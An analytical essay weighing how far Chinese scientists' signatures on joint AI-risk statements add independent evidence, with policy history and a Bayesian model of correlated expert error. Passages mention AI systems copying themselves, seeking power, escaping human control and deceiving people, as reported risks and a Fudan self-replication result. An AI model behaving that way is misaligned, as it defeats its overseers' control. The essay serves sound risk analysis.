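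Some of the borrowing has no citation. The article warns that a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles, a close variant of an example in Bostrom's book. It also calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, then says that only emulating a whole brain could reproduce those values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds this incoherent. Bostrom's chapter on the subject helps explain the inconsistency. It discusses evolution, reinforcement learning and the gradual accumulation of values in the same order, and doubts that the last would work outside an emulated brain. The authors seem to have condensed the chapter without marking where one option ended and the next began.

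Their own contributions are mostly about how to build general AI and make it safer. They think it might come from computers that imitate neurons, which is Huang's speciality, and they suggest standardised components and a monitoring system that would work like an immune system. These ideas show that they had thought about the subject, but don't provide separate grounds for thinking it dangerous. Because the paper has seven authors, it is impossible to tell whether Huang wrote the passages that follow Bostrom.

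The article offers little support for the opinion claim in that period. Its authors complained that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about the security of general AI.

Some Chinese scholars have made more distinctively Chinese arguments. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, names strong AI as a major future risk in *人工智能风险研究* (2020) and argues that ethics codes and corporate self-regulation could not contain it. The paper's keywords include 致毁知识 ("ruin-causing knowledge"), a concept from Chinese writing on dangerous science rather than from the Western AI debate. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated a long essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Wang Yanyu, Zhao and Gao are not known signatories. Their writings are some evidence that Chinese scholars worried about AI without being invited to a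 meeting, but they don't make the signatories' own views more independent.

Zeng Yi has the clearest early record among the signatories. His 2021 survey asked Chinese respondents whether strong AI threatened humanity's existence, which shows that he took the possibility seriously but not where he got the idea. Fu Ying and Xue Lan also addressed the control of AI before 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu led work in 2019 on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable, and Xue chaired the body that issued China's ethical norms for AI in 2021, which called for AI to stay under human control at all times.

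Words such as "controllable" may have had a different meaning in early Chinese documents than in a statement on extinction. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, points out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Treating every early use of the word as a warning about losing control of AI will therefore date the concern too early.

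### What signatories say in China

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that there was no question that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the cause could be either the nature of the machines or malicious people. This is far stronger than the "may pose" of the Oxford statement he had helped to launch, so the joint text evidently didn't overstate his views. He also raised a more ordinary problem at the conference, saying that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*).

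No Western group was hosting him, but the conference was also an international meeting on AI governance. That day Xue Lan chaired part of a forum on frontier AI in which Yao took part, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). The next day Concordia AI held its own forum there, with Ya-Qin Zhang and Bengio among the speakers. Three of the most frequent Chinese signatories were speaking in their own country, but at an event with many foreign colleagues, and Zhang was on the same programme as Bengio, a co-signatory.

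Yao returned to the subject at the 2025 conference, where he told a Chinese news outlet that general AI was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees (Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He had signed the Shanghai statement with Hinton days earlier.

Huang's comments are better evidence on this point. Many of the speeches and interviews in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from Chinese platforms or events with entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. In 2024 Huang predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do anything people can do, and asked what would then be left for people. In mid-2025 he claimed, implausibly, that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the 2023 open letter calling for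 a six-month pause. He said this in Chinese to a Chinese interviewer, which he would have had little reason to do if he were performing for foreigners.

In 2026, similar warnings came from people who are not known signatories. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, discussed the risks of AI agents with a Chinese newspaper, and China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) carried excerpts in English. A Fudan University think-tank published Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a Chinese report on risk in an age of superintelligence, for that year's Shanghai conference. None of its named contributors is a known signatory.

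Huang's speeches in China are evidence that he was sincere and did not sign only to please foreign colleagues, and they support the opinion claim a little. They don't show that he reached his views independently, because a scientist convinced by Bostrom's book would repeat its arguments as readily in Chinese as in English. The speeches therefore don't establish how far he shares his foreign colleagues' mistakes.

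*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to present themselves as members of a global class of technical visionaries, which raises some doubt about their sincerity. It suggests this is more likely the more recent and less substantial their interest is. Huang has been commenting on the subject for a decade, so the description fits him poorly.

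### Different reasons, dates and remedies

Chinese scientists often say that AI will become dangerous when it acquires consciousness. The 2021 article lists the uncontrollability of consciousness as one of three sources of risk. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua who is not a known signatory, has warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness". Russell, by contrast, has long argued that a machine competently pursuing the wrong objective is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

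If the two sides really disagree about this, they probably didn't copy the reason from each other. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang's phrase refers to an AI having a mixture of long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and strategic planning. If so, much of the difference is in vocabulary, because Western researchers fear the same things under other names. Alternatively, the idea may come from science fiction, which both sides share.

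Zhang has a second argument that is harder to trace to the West. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. On this view, AI would be dangerous even if Bostrom's forecast of superintelligence were wrong. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, the security company whose head, Tian Tian, signed the Beijing statement. Tian may share the argument, but RealAI also sells protection against the problem Zhang describes.

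Yao's point about theoretical guarantees is a natural one for someone who has spent his career proving things about algorithms. But Russell has also campaigned for provably beneficial AI, and several Western researchers have proposed building "guaranteed safe" systems. Yao may have recognised a gap in his own field, or he may have heard Russell describe it and agreed.

The forecasts differ more. Since 2015, Huang has expected general AI in about 2045. Hinton said in 2023 that it might take five to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Zeng and Sun likewise found that most of their respondents in 2021 did not expect strong AI within ten years, and that these respondents' forecasts were later than those in surveys outside China. A later date is some evidence against simple copying. However, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had made 2045 famous as the date of the "singularity", and his ideas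 were circulating on WeChat in early 2015. Huang could have taken his date from Kurzweil while disagreeing with Hinton.

The Chinese signatories tend to want more safety work rather than less development. Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Two of Zhou's co-authors on that proposal, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, have signed IDAIS statements. The graph may not be entirely Zhou's own idea, since he introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI systems, had published a similar one.

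The laboratory's longer plan arranges safety methods in its own way, but many of the ideas in it are Western. It sorts the methods into three levels, loosely following the "ladder" of causal reasoning developed by the American computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the top level, a system keeps revising its understanding of human values, which resembles Russell's idea that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

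One would also expect people living under a government that wants rapid AI development to prefer defences against AI to limits on AI itself. Huang might recommend defences in public even if he privately favoured a ban. Disagreement about what to do also has little bearing on whether the danger is real, which is the question the discount applies to. Tse, whose work involves talking to both sides, told CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. If he is right, the differences in content are a matter of emphasis.

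Even when Chinese signatories give different reasons from Western ones, they may not have reached their conclusions independently. A scientist can accept a conclusion because respected colleagues hold it, then find support for it in their own speciality. Yao's guarantees and the laboratory's causal ladder both fit the specialities of the people who proposed them, but we would expect that whether or not those people reached their conclusions independently. An argument published before its author met the Western signatories would be better evidence, but neither of these was published that early.

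### The falling cost of a warning

A warning is more credible when it harms the person who gives it than when it helps them. The most obvious way a warning could harm a Chinese scientist is by conflicting with national policy, which has changed considerably since 2021.

| Date | Document or speech | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms | AI should always remain under human control |
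| Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference | Refers explicitly to loss of control over AI |
| Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows signs of improving itself, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control |

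The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the wording of the first two frameworks and reports that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also read the second framework as a sign of growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of openly released models. Arcesati calls Xi's speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, though she doubts that China's leaders worry about it the way Western safety researchers do.

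The third framework came out on 14 September 2026. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls in its preface for vigilance about self-improving AI, and a page later makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

A scientist who warns about loss of control in 2026 is therefore repeating something close to official language. There were earlier signs that such warnings were tolerated. A Tsinghua institute put the Venice statement on its website within weeks of the meeting (Tsinghua AIR, *Western and Chinese scientists*, 2024). In January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). Weng, who held a post at the Communist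 Party's training school, discussed an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025). In July 2025, around the time of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, the city's party secretary received Hinton and other conference guests, TMTPost reported.

The date of a signature therefore matters. Of the 61 known Chinese signatures, counting Yao's on the Red Lines call, 25 date from before September 2024, when the first framework appeared. Another 12 come from the Venice meeting that same month, and 24 are later. The early signatures were riskier because the signatories could not know that policy would move toward their position. They may have helped to move it, since Singer and colleagues think this group of experts may have influenced Xi's thinking. If so, their signing is part of the reason that signing carries little risk today.

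Still, the risk may not have been great. The 2021 norms already endorsed human control, and there is no public evidence that any signatory suffered for signing. Doubters also seem free to speak. Tsinghua CISS, the centre Fu Ying leads, published an essay that describes the agreement at such conferences as an "apparent consensus" and raises the question of why the threat, if truly existential, has not united humanity. This makes it less likely that Tsinghua's signatories were following orders, but also suggests that they were not defying any.

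Beijing now accepts much of the warning about AI risk but rejects calls to slow AI down. When the heads of several American companies called for a more moderate pace in September 2026, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and Global Times called it a Cold War tactic, according to CNA. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. A day later its spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. A Chinese scientist who endorsed a slowdown would therefore be contradicting Beijing's position, which would be much stronger evidence of independent judgement than signing another statement about risk.

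Huang's signature on the 2023 pause letter is a weaker sign of separate judgement than it appears. The letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese developer was then close to building one. A pause would have held back OpenAI and given Huang's academy time to catch up. His later behaviour doesn't suggest much sacrifice either. He has called for as much investment in responding to the risks as in development, but his academy has not become a major producer of safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has put far more of its resources into safety.

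Other signatories differ in whether signing served their employers' interests. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie accepted limits on their own company, Zhipu AI, though a ban on self-replication restricted the company little in 2024, when it had no evident plan to sell systems that copied themselves. Tian Tian sells AI security and Zeng directs a safety institute in Beijing, so public concern about AI helps both their organisations.

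### Which signatories pass

The table gives a judgement on the 11 signatories about whom there is most to say. "Unclear" means the evidence above doesn't settle the matter.

| Signatory | Concern before May 2023 | Same view at home | Own reasons or remedies | Cost to the signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Partly; the 2021 article leans on Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Slight |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Partly, through his surveys | Unclear | Perhaps some in 2023 |
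| Andrew Yao | None known | Yes, with foreign guests present | Partly | Perhaps some in 2023 |
| Xue Lan | Partly; "control" is ambiguous | Partly | Unclear | Little |
| Fu Ying | Partly; "control" is ambiguous | Unclear | Unclear | Little |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | None known | Partly, alongside Bengio | Partly; stresses investment | Perhaps some in 2023 |
| Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | None known | Unclear | Unclear | Slight |
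| Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | None known | Unclear | Partly | Little |
| Tian Tian | None known | Unclear | Unclear | None; his company benefits |

Huang comes closest to passing all four tests, but he seems to have taken much of his argument that AI is dangerous from Bostrom. Zeng does best on timing. Nobody seems to have compiled what the other 17 known signatories said about AI risk before they signed, and many of them were students or junior researchers for much of that time.

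Yao's signature is the hardest to weigh as evidence of independent judgement. Selection weakens it less than almost any other signature, but his known warnings all date from 2023 or later, after he had begun to discuss AI publicly with Russell. A pre-2023 interview or lecture in which he expressed the same fear would be stronger evidence that the Chinese signatories reached their views independently than another dozen signatures would be.

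## What the agreement is worth after the discounts

The discounts for shared error and selection remove most, but not all, of the evidence that the Chinese signatures would otherwise add for the risk claim. On middle estimates, 17 Chinese signatories together add about half as much evidence as one fully independent person would.

### The channels side by side

| Channel | Share of error common to both countries | Middle value | Strength of the evidence | Claim it weakens |
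|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 | Fair on where people studied; nothing on their errors | Risk |
| Literature, conferences and evidence | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.17 | Good on what both sides could read; poor on how it changed their views | Risk |
| Organisers, funders and joint drafting | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.10 | Good on who met and who paid; poor on the effect | Risk; opinion slightly, since agreed wording hides individual views |
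| Total | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.30 | | |
| Selection | None; lowers the likelihood ratio | | Good that it happened; poor on how strong it was | Both, but opinion far more |
| Official pressure | None; lowers the likelihood ratio | | No public sign of it | Both |

The total is 0.14 only if all three channels are at the bottom of their ranges, and 0.46 only if all three are at the top. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the total more likely lies between 0.20 and 0.40. But all three estimates depend on guesses about how much a book or a meeting changes what a scientist believes, so anyone who guessed too high for one channel has probably guessed too high for the others.

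### Why the discounts do not multiply

Multiplying a separate discount for each channel overstates the total discount when the channels affect the same people. Suppose ten of 20 Chinese scientists studied in the West. Because they know people abroad and read English easily, the same ten read the Western literature and receive the invitations. Each of the three channels then affects half of the group. The other ten scientists are unaffected by any channel, but multiplying the three halves would leave only an eighth of the group, or 2.5 scientists.

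The table assigns each mistake to only one channel, so none is counted twice in the total. If the training share also included mistakes that former students met in their later reading, it would be 0.10. With literature still at 0.17, the total would be 0.37, and 0.07 of that would be counted twice.

Even when the channels are completely separate, the correct method is to add their shares and apply the formula once. With the inputs used below, training alone would leave 89 per cent of what the Chinese group would add if the two sides shared no error. Literature alone would leave 51 per cent, and organisers and drafting 68 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 31 per cent, which is slightly higher than the correct figure of 28 per cent.

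### The risk claim

This calculation assumes 17 signatories on each side, the number of Chinese names that FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists for the first three meetings. Using all 30 non-Chinese signatories would change the result very little.

The other inputs are illustrative. The error correlation within each group is 0.5, the reader starts with a 10 per cent probability that the risk claim is true, and each fully independent signatory has a likelihood ratio of 2. That ratio already allows for some selection. The earlier invented ratio of 3 falls to 2 if concerned scientists are 4.3 times as likely as unconcerned ones to be asked to sign.

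For the Western group alone,

effective number = 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.5) = 17/9 = 1.89

The group's likelihood ratio is 2 to the power 1.89, or 3.7. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 3.7 to 9, which is a probability of 29 per cent. With both groups, and b as the correlation between them,

effective number = 34 / (9 + 17b)

| Correlation between countries (b) | Effective number | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the risk claim |
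|---|---|---|---|
| Western group only | 1.89 | 3.7 | 29% |
| 0 | 3.78 | 13.7 | 60% |
| 0.14 | 2.99 | 7.9 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 2.41 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 0.46 | 2.02 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 1.94 | 3.8 | 30% |

If the two groups were completely separate, the Chinese signatures would raise the probability from 29 to 60 per cent. On the middle estimate, they raise it by only eight points. Literature reduces the increase more than the other channels do. Without literature, the probability would be 48 per cent, compared with 43 per cent without organisers and drafting and 39 per cent without training.

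These are probabilities that AI poses a serious risk, not that a catastrophe will happen. Someone could be sure that the risk is serious and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

The calculation is also generous to the IDAIS lists, because it counts each name on a negotiated text as a separate verdict.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, with b at 0.30. The last column gives the factor by which the Chinese signatures multiply the odds obtained from the Western signatures.

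| Input | Values tried | Final probability | Multiplier from the Chinese group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | 37% | 1.44 |
| Starting probability | 2% to 30% | 10% to 70% | 1.44 |
| Likelihood ratio per independent signatory | 1.2 to 3 | 15% to 61% | 1.10 to 1.78 |
| Correlation between countries | 0.46 to 0.14 | 31% to 47% | 1.10 to 2.14 |
| Correlation within each country | 0.8 to 0.4 | 28% to 42% | 1.48 to 1.34 |
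| Signatories on each side | 10 to 50 | 36% to 38% | 1.45 to 1.42 |

The starting probability has the largest effect on a reader's final probability, but it doesn't change how much the Chinese signatures multiply the odds. That multiplier depends mostly on the correlation between countries and on the likelihood ratio. The number of signatories, which organisers and newspapers usually put first, has the least effect.

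Surveys of AI researchers don't supply a starting probability, because they already measure expert opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent for a 2023 survey and describes individual estimates from almost zero to near certainty. If a "serious" risk means at least a 5 per cent chance, half of AI Impacts' respondents already accept the risk claim, and a starting point of 10 per cent looks low. But a reader who starts higher for that reason has already counted expert opinion once, and adding the signatures at full weight would count some of it again, because many of those respondents have read the same literature as the signatories.

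National incentives may also make the likelihood ratio for the Chinese signatures higher than the Western one, or selection may make it lower. A rough estimate applies a separate ratio to the 0.52 of a signatory that the Chinese group adds. A ratio of 1.2 for the Chinese side alone gives a final probability of 31 per cent, and a ratio of 3 gives 42 per cent. Strong selection could therefore remove nearly all the value of the Chinese agreement even if the two sides shared few errors.

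The correlation within each country is the only input that can be compared with a measured value. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied professional economists' forecasts from a quarterly US survey between 1968 and 2023. The forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Both ranges are above the 0.5 assumed here, although Diebold, Mora and Shin call a value of about 0.5 realistic.

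Economists' forecast errors are probably more correlated than AI scientists' errors would be. When a pandemic or an oil shock arrives after the forecasts are in, all the economists miss it, however differently they reasoned. Estimates of how dangerous AI is now contain less of that kind of error. INSEAD Knowledge mentions an average correlation of 0.6 in earlier research on managers' sales forecasts, but that figure is for the forecasts themselves, not their errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert panels' answers with the true values and found that the accuracy of the experts' central estimates was only "modestly dependent". Assuming a correlation of 0.5 is therefore defensible, though 0.7 would be too.

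Changing one input at a time also hides a connection between two of them. The error that both countries share is part of the error that compatriots share, so a lower b should normally mean a lower correlation within each country. If causes internal to one country always account for 0.20 of that correlation, then with b at 0.14 the Western group alone would bring a reader to 41 per cent, and both groups together to 62 per cent. With b at 0.46, the figures would be 24 and 27 per cent. The Chinese group then adds 4 to 21 points, compared with 2 to 18 if the correlation within each country stays at 0.5.

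### Ten more names or one outsider

Suppose ten more Chinese scientists of the same kind sign, making 27 Chinese signatories and 17 Western ones. If the reader weights the two groups optimally, the effective number rises from 2.41 to 2.43, and the probability that the risk claim is true rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. Even unlimited signatures on both sides would raise the effective number only to 2.5 and the probability to 39 per cent. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same kind of ceiling when experts state probabilities instead of signing or declining.

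Without good weighting, the ten extra names can lower the effective number. In a simple average of all 44 people, it falls slightly, to 2.40, because the errors that the Chinese signatories share carry more weight. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) avoids this problem for experts who fall into separate clusters by averaging within each cluster first and then combining the averages. Readers weighing the joint statements should likewise treat the signatories as two groups, because in a single list the larger group counts for more.

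Suppose one Chinese scientist outside all three shared channels signs instead of the ten. She trained in China, formed her view from her own experiments rather than from the Western arguments, and has never attended a joint meeting. She lives under the same government and reads the same newspapers as the other Chinese signatories, so her errors correlate at 0.20 with theirs, but not with the Western group's. She adds 0.65 to the effective number, about 40 times as much as the ten together, and raises the probability from 37 to 48 per cent. If her errors were uncorrelated with everyone else's, she would add 1 and raise the probability to 54 per cent.

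This assumes that she is as reliable as the others, but a scientist who has never faced foreign criticism may make more mistakes of her own. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models this trade-off and finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members have the least in common should be the majority in a large one. The joint statements already have plenty of eminent signatories, so the next invitation would do more good if it went to someone who came to the subject by a different route.

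No known Chinese signatory fits her description. Even Huang leaned on Bostrom, and Xudong Pan adapted an American test.

### The opinion claim

Shared error hardly matters for the opinion claim, so the 0.30 has no place in this calculation and selection decides almost everything.

Suppose that 40 per cent of Chinese AI scientists are concerned about catastrophe if the opinion claim is true, and 10 per cent if it is false. Suppose also that concerned scientists are 100 times as likely as unconcerned ones to pass every step before signing, and that those who pass sign only if they are concerned. About 98.5 per cent of those who pass would then sign if the claim is true, and 92 per cent if it is false, so each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.07.

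If exactly 17 Chinese scientists had taken part and all 17 had signed, their joint likelihood ratio would be 3.4. But we don't know how many took part, which pushes the ratio back towards 1. A ratio of 1.2 for the whole list seems generous, and it would move a reader who began at 30 per cent to 34 per cent.

Collections of quotations from the same people add even less. MIRI's collection includes Yao's 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and Zeng Yi's statement to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, but both men are already on the lists.

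The surveys can raise a reader's estimate further. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, about 44 of 61 honoured Chinese experts said that strong AI posed an existential risk. If only 10 per cent of such experts held that view, those who did must have been about 23 times as likely to answer the survey as the rest, compared with about four times as likely if 40 per cent held it. A reader who finds the smaller response bias five times as plausible as the larger should multiply by five the odds that the true share is 40 per cent rather than 10 per cent, which raises the probability from 34 per cent to 72 per cent.

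The finding that 72 per cent saw an existential risk shows only a weak kind of concern. About 69 per cent of the same experts thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with people, so at least four in ten must have given both answers. The survey counts people as concerned if they believe that a disaster is possible but that things will probably go well, even if they never think about the subject at work.

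Few AI researchers seem to worry about existential risk more than any other AI risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 3 per cent of those who answered an open question about their greatest worry named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent.

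The paper doesn't give separate results for China, but its totals limit how many respondents there could have named existential risk. About 300 respondents worked in China. If 40 per cent of them had named existential risk, that would be about 120 people, but only about 110 gave that answer across all 92 countries. The limit applies only to those who replied to an English questionnaire, and a person can fear a catastrophe while worrying more about misinformation. Still, catastrophe is very unlikely to be the main worry of a large share of Chinese AI researchers.

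O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts' surveys show little about the diversity of researchers' views, because the surveys ask for the probability of a catastrophe and leave no room for other ways of seeing risk. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. The objection also applies to Zeng and Sun's question. But an open question would record only the first thing that comes to a respondent's mind.

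Other Chinese evidence points to general optimism about AI. In the April 2023 survey by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 86 per cent of respondents expected further work on large models to benefit society. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), in which students ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, found that 80 per cent of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University expected AI to do more good than harm. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested mainly in making money. Several German and British interviewees were similarly sceptical, so the contrast may be more between Silicon Valley and everywhere else than between China and the West.

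An essay on Tsinghua CISS's website goes further and treats talk of "existential risks" as an American emphasis that makes American companies indispensable to controlling the danger. Evidently, not everyone published by Fu Ying's own centre agrees with what she signed.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

As a measurement, the result of 37 per cent is a guess, because nobody knows the true value of any input. The final probability is 3 per cent if the starting probability, the likelihood ratio and the correlation between countries all take their least favourable values from the sensitivity table, and 92 per cent if they all take their most favourable values.

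More research would not soon fix this. Diebold and colleagues had more than 50 years of quarterly forecasts to compare with outcomes, but could estimate one of the correlations for inflation only as 0.58 with a standard error of 0.08. For warnings about AI catastrophe, there are no resolved cases to learn from. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that when experts may be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn how best to combine experts' forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts are independent given the truth, the number needed doesn't depend on how many there are.

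The weak points in this calculation are the guessed inputs and the step from an average error to a likelihood ratio. The formula is less of a problem. Diebold and colleagues prove that it exactly describes the error of a group's simple average when it uses average values for variance and correlation, even if some forecasters are more accurate than others.

Across the same extreme cases that produced 3 and 92 per cent, the Chinese group's agreement multiplies the odds by between 1.02 and 3.3. In the favourable case, it would have multiplied them by 8 if the group were completely independent. Extra names from the same circle don't matter much anywhere in the ranges.

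Commentators who leave out the numbers still make assumptions about b. One who calls the Chinese signatures independent confirmation assumes b is close to zero, and one who dismisses them as an echo assumes it is close to the correlation within a country. Writing down an estimate at least lets others point out which channel it gets wrong.

### The objection that arguments count, not heads

Others would say that counting signatories is irrelevant, because whether AI is dangerous depends on what the systems do, not on who signed a letter. That is mostly right for a reader who can judge the research, since she has already considered much of the evidence that persuaded the signatories.

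Cooke's data give this objection some support, because agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also gives it some support, because it found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Counting all experts equally would mix people on both sides of the question who have assessed the arguments with people who barely know them.

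Most readers, however, can't judge whether a test of deception was well designed or whether an argument about goal-seeking machines has a gap. They have to rely on experts, and their practical choice is how carefully to weigh what those experts say.

A reader who judges the arguments directly can still make the same errors as the signatories. A Western reader who forms her view from Bostrom, Russell and the companies' reports has had much the same education in the subject as they have. If she counts her verdict as further evidence, she enters the formula as an eighteenth Western signatory and adds less than 0.01 to the effective number. To add more, she would have to check something the signatories took on trust, such as whether Fudan's self-replication result holds when a model has to break into the files it is copying.
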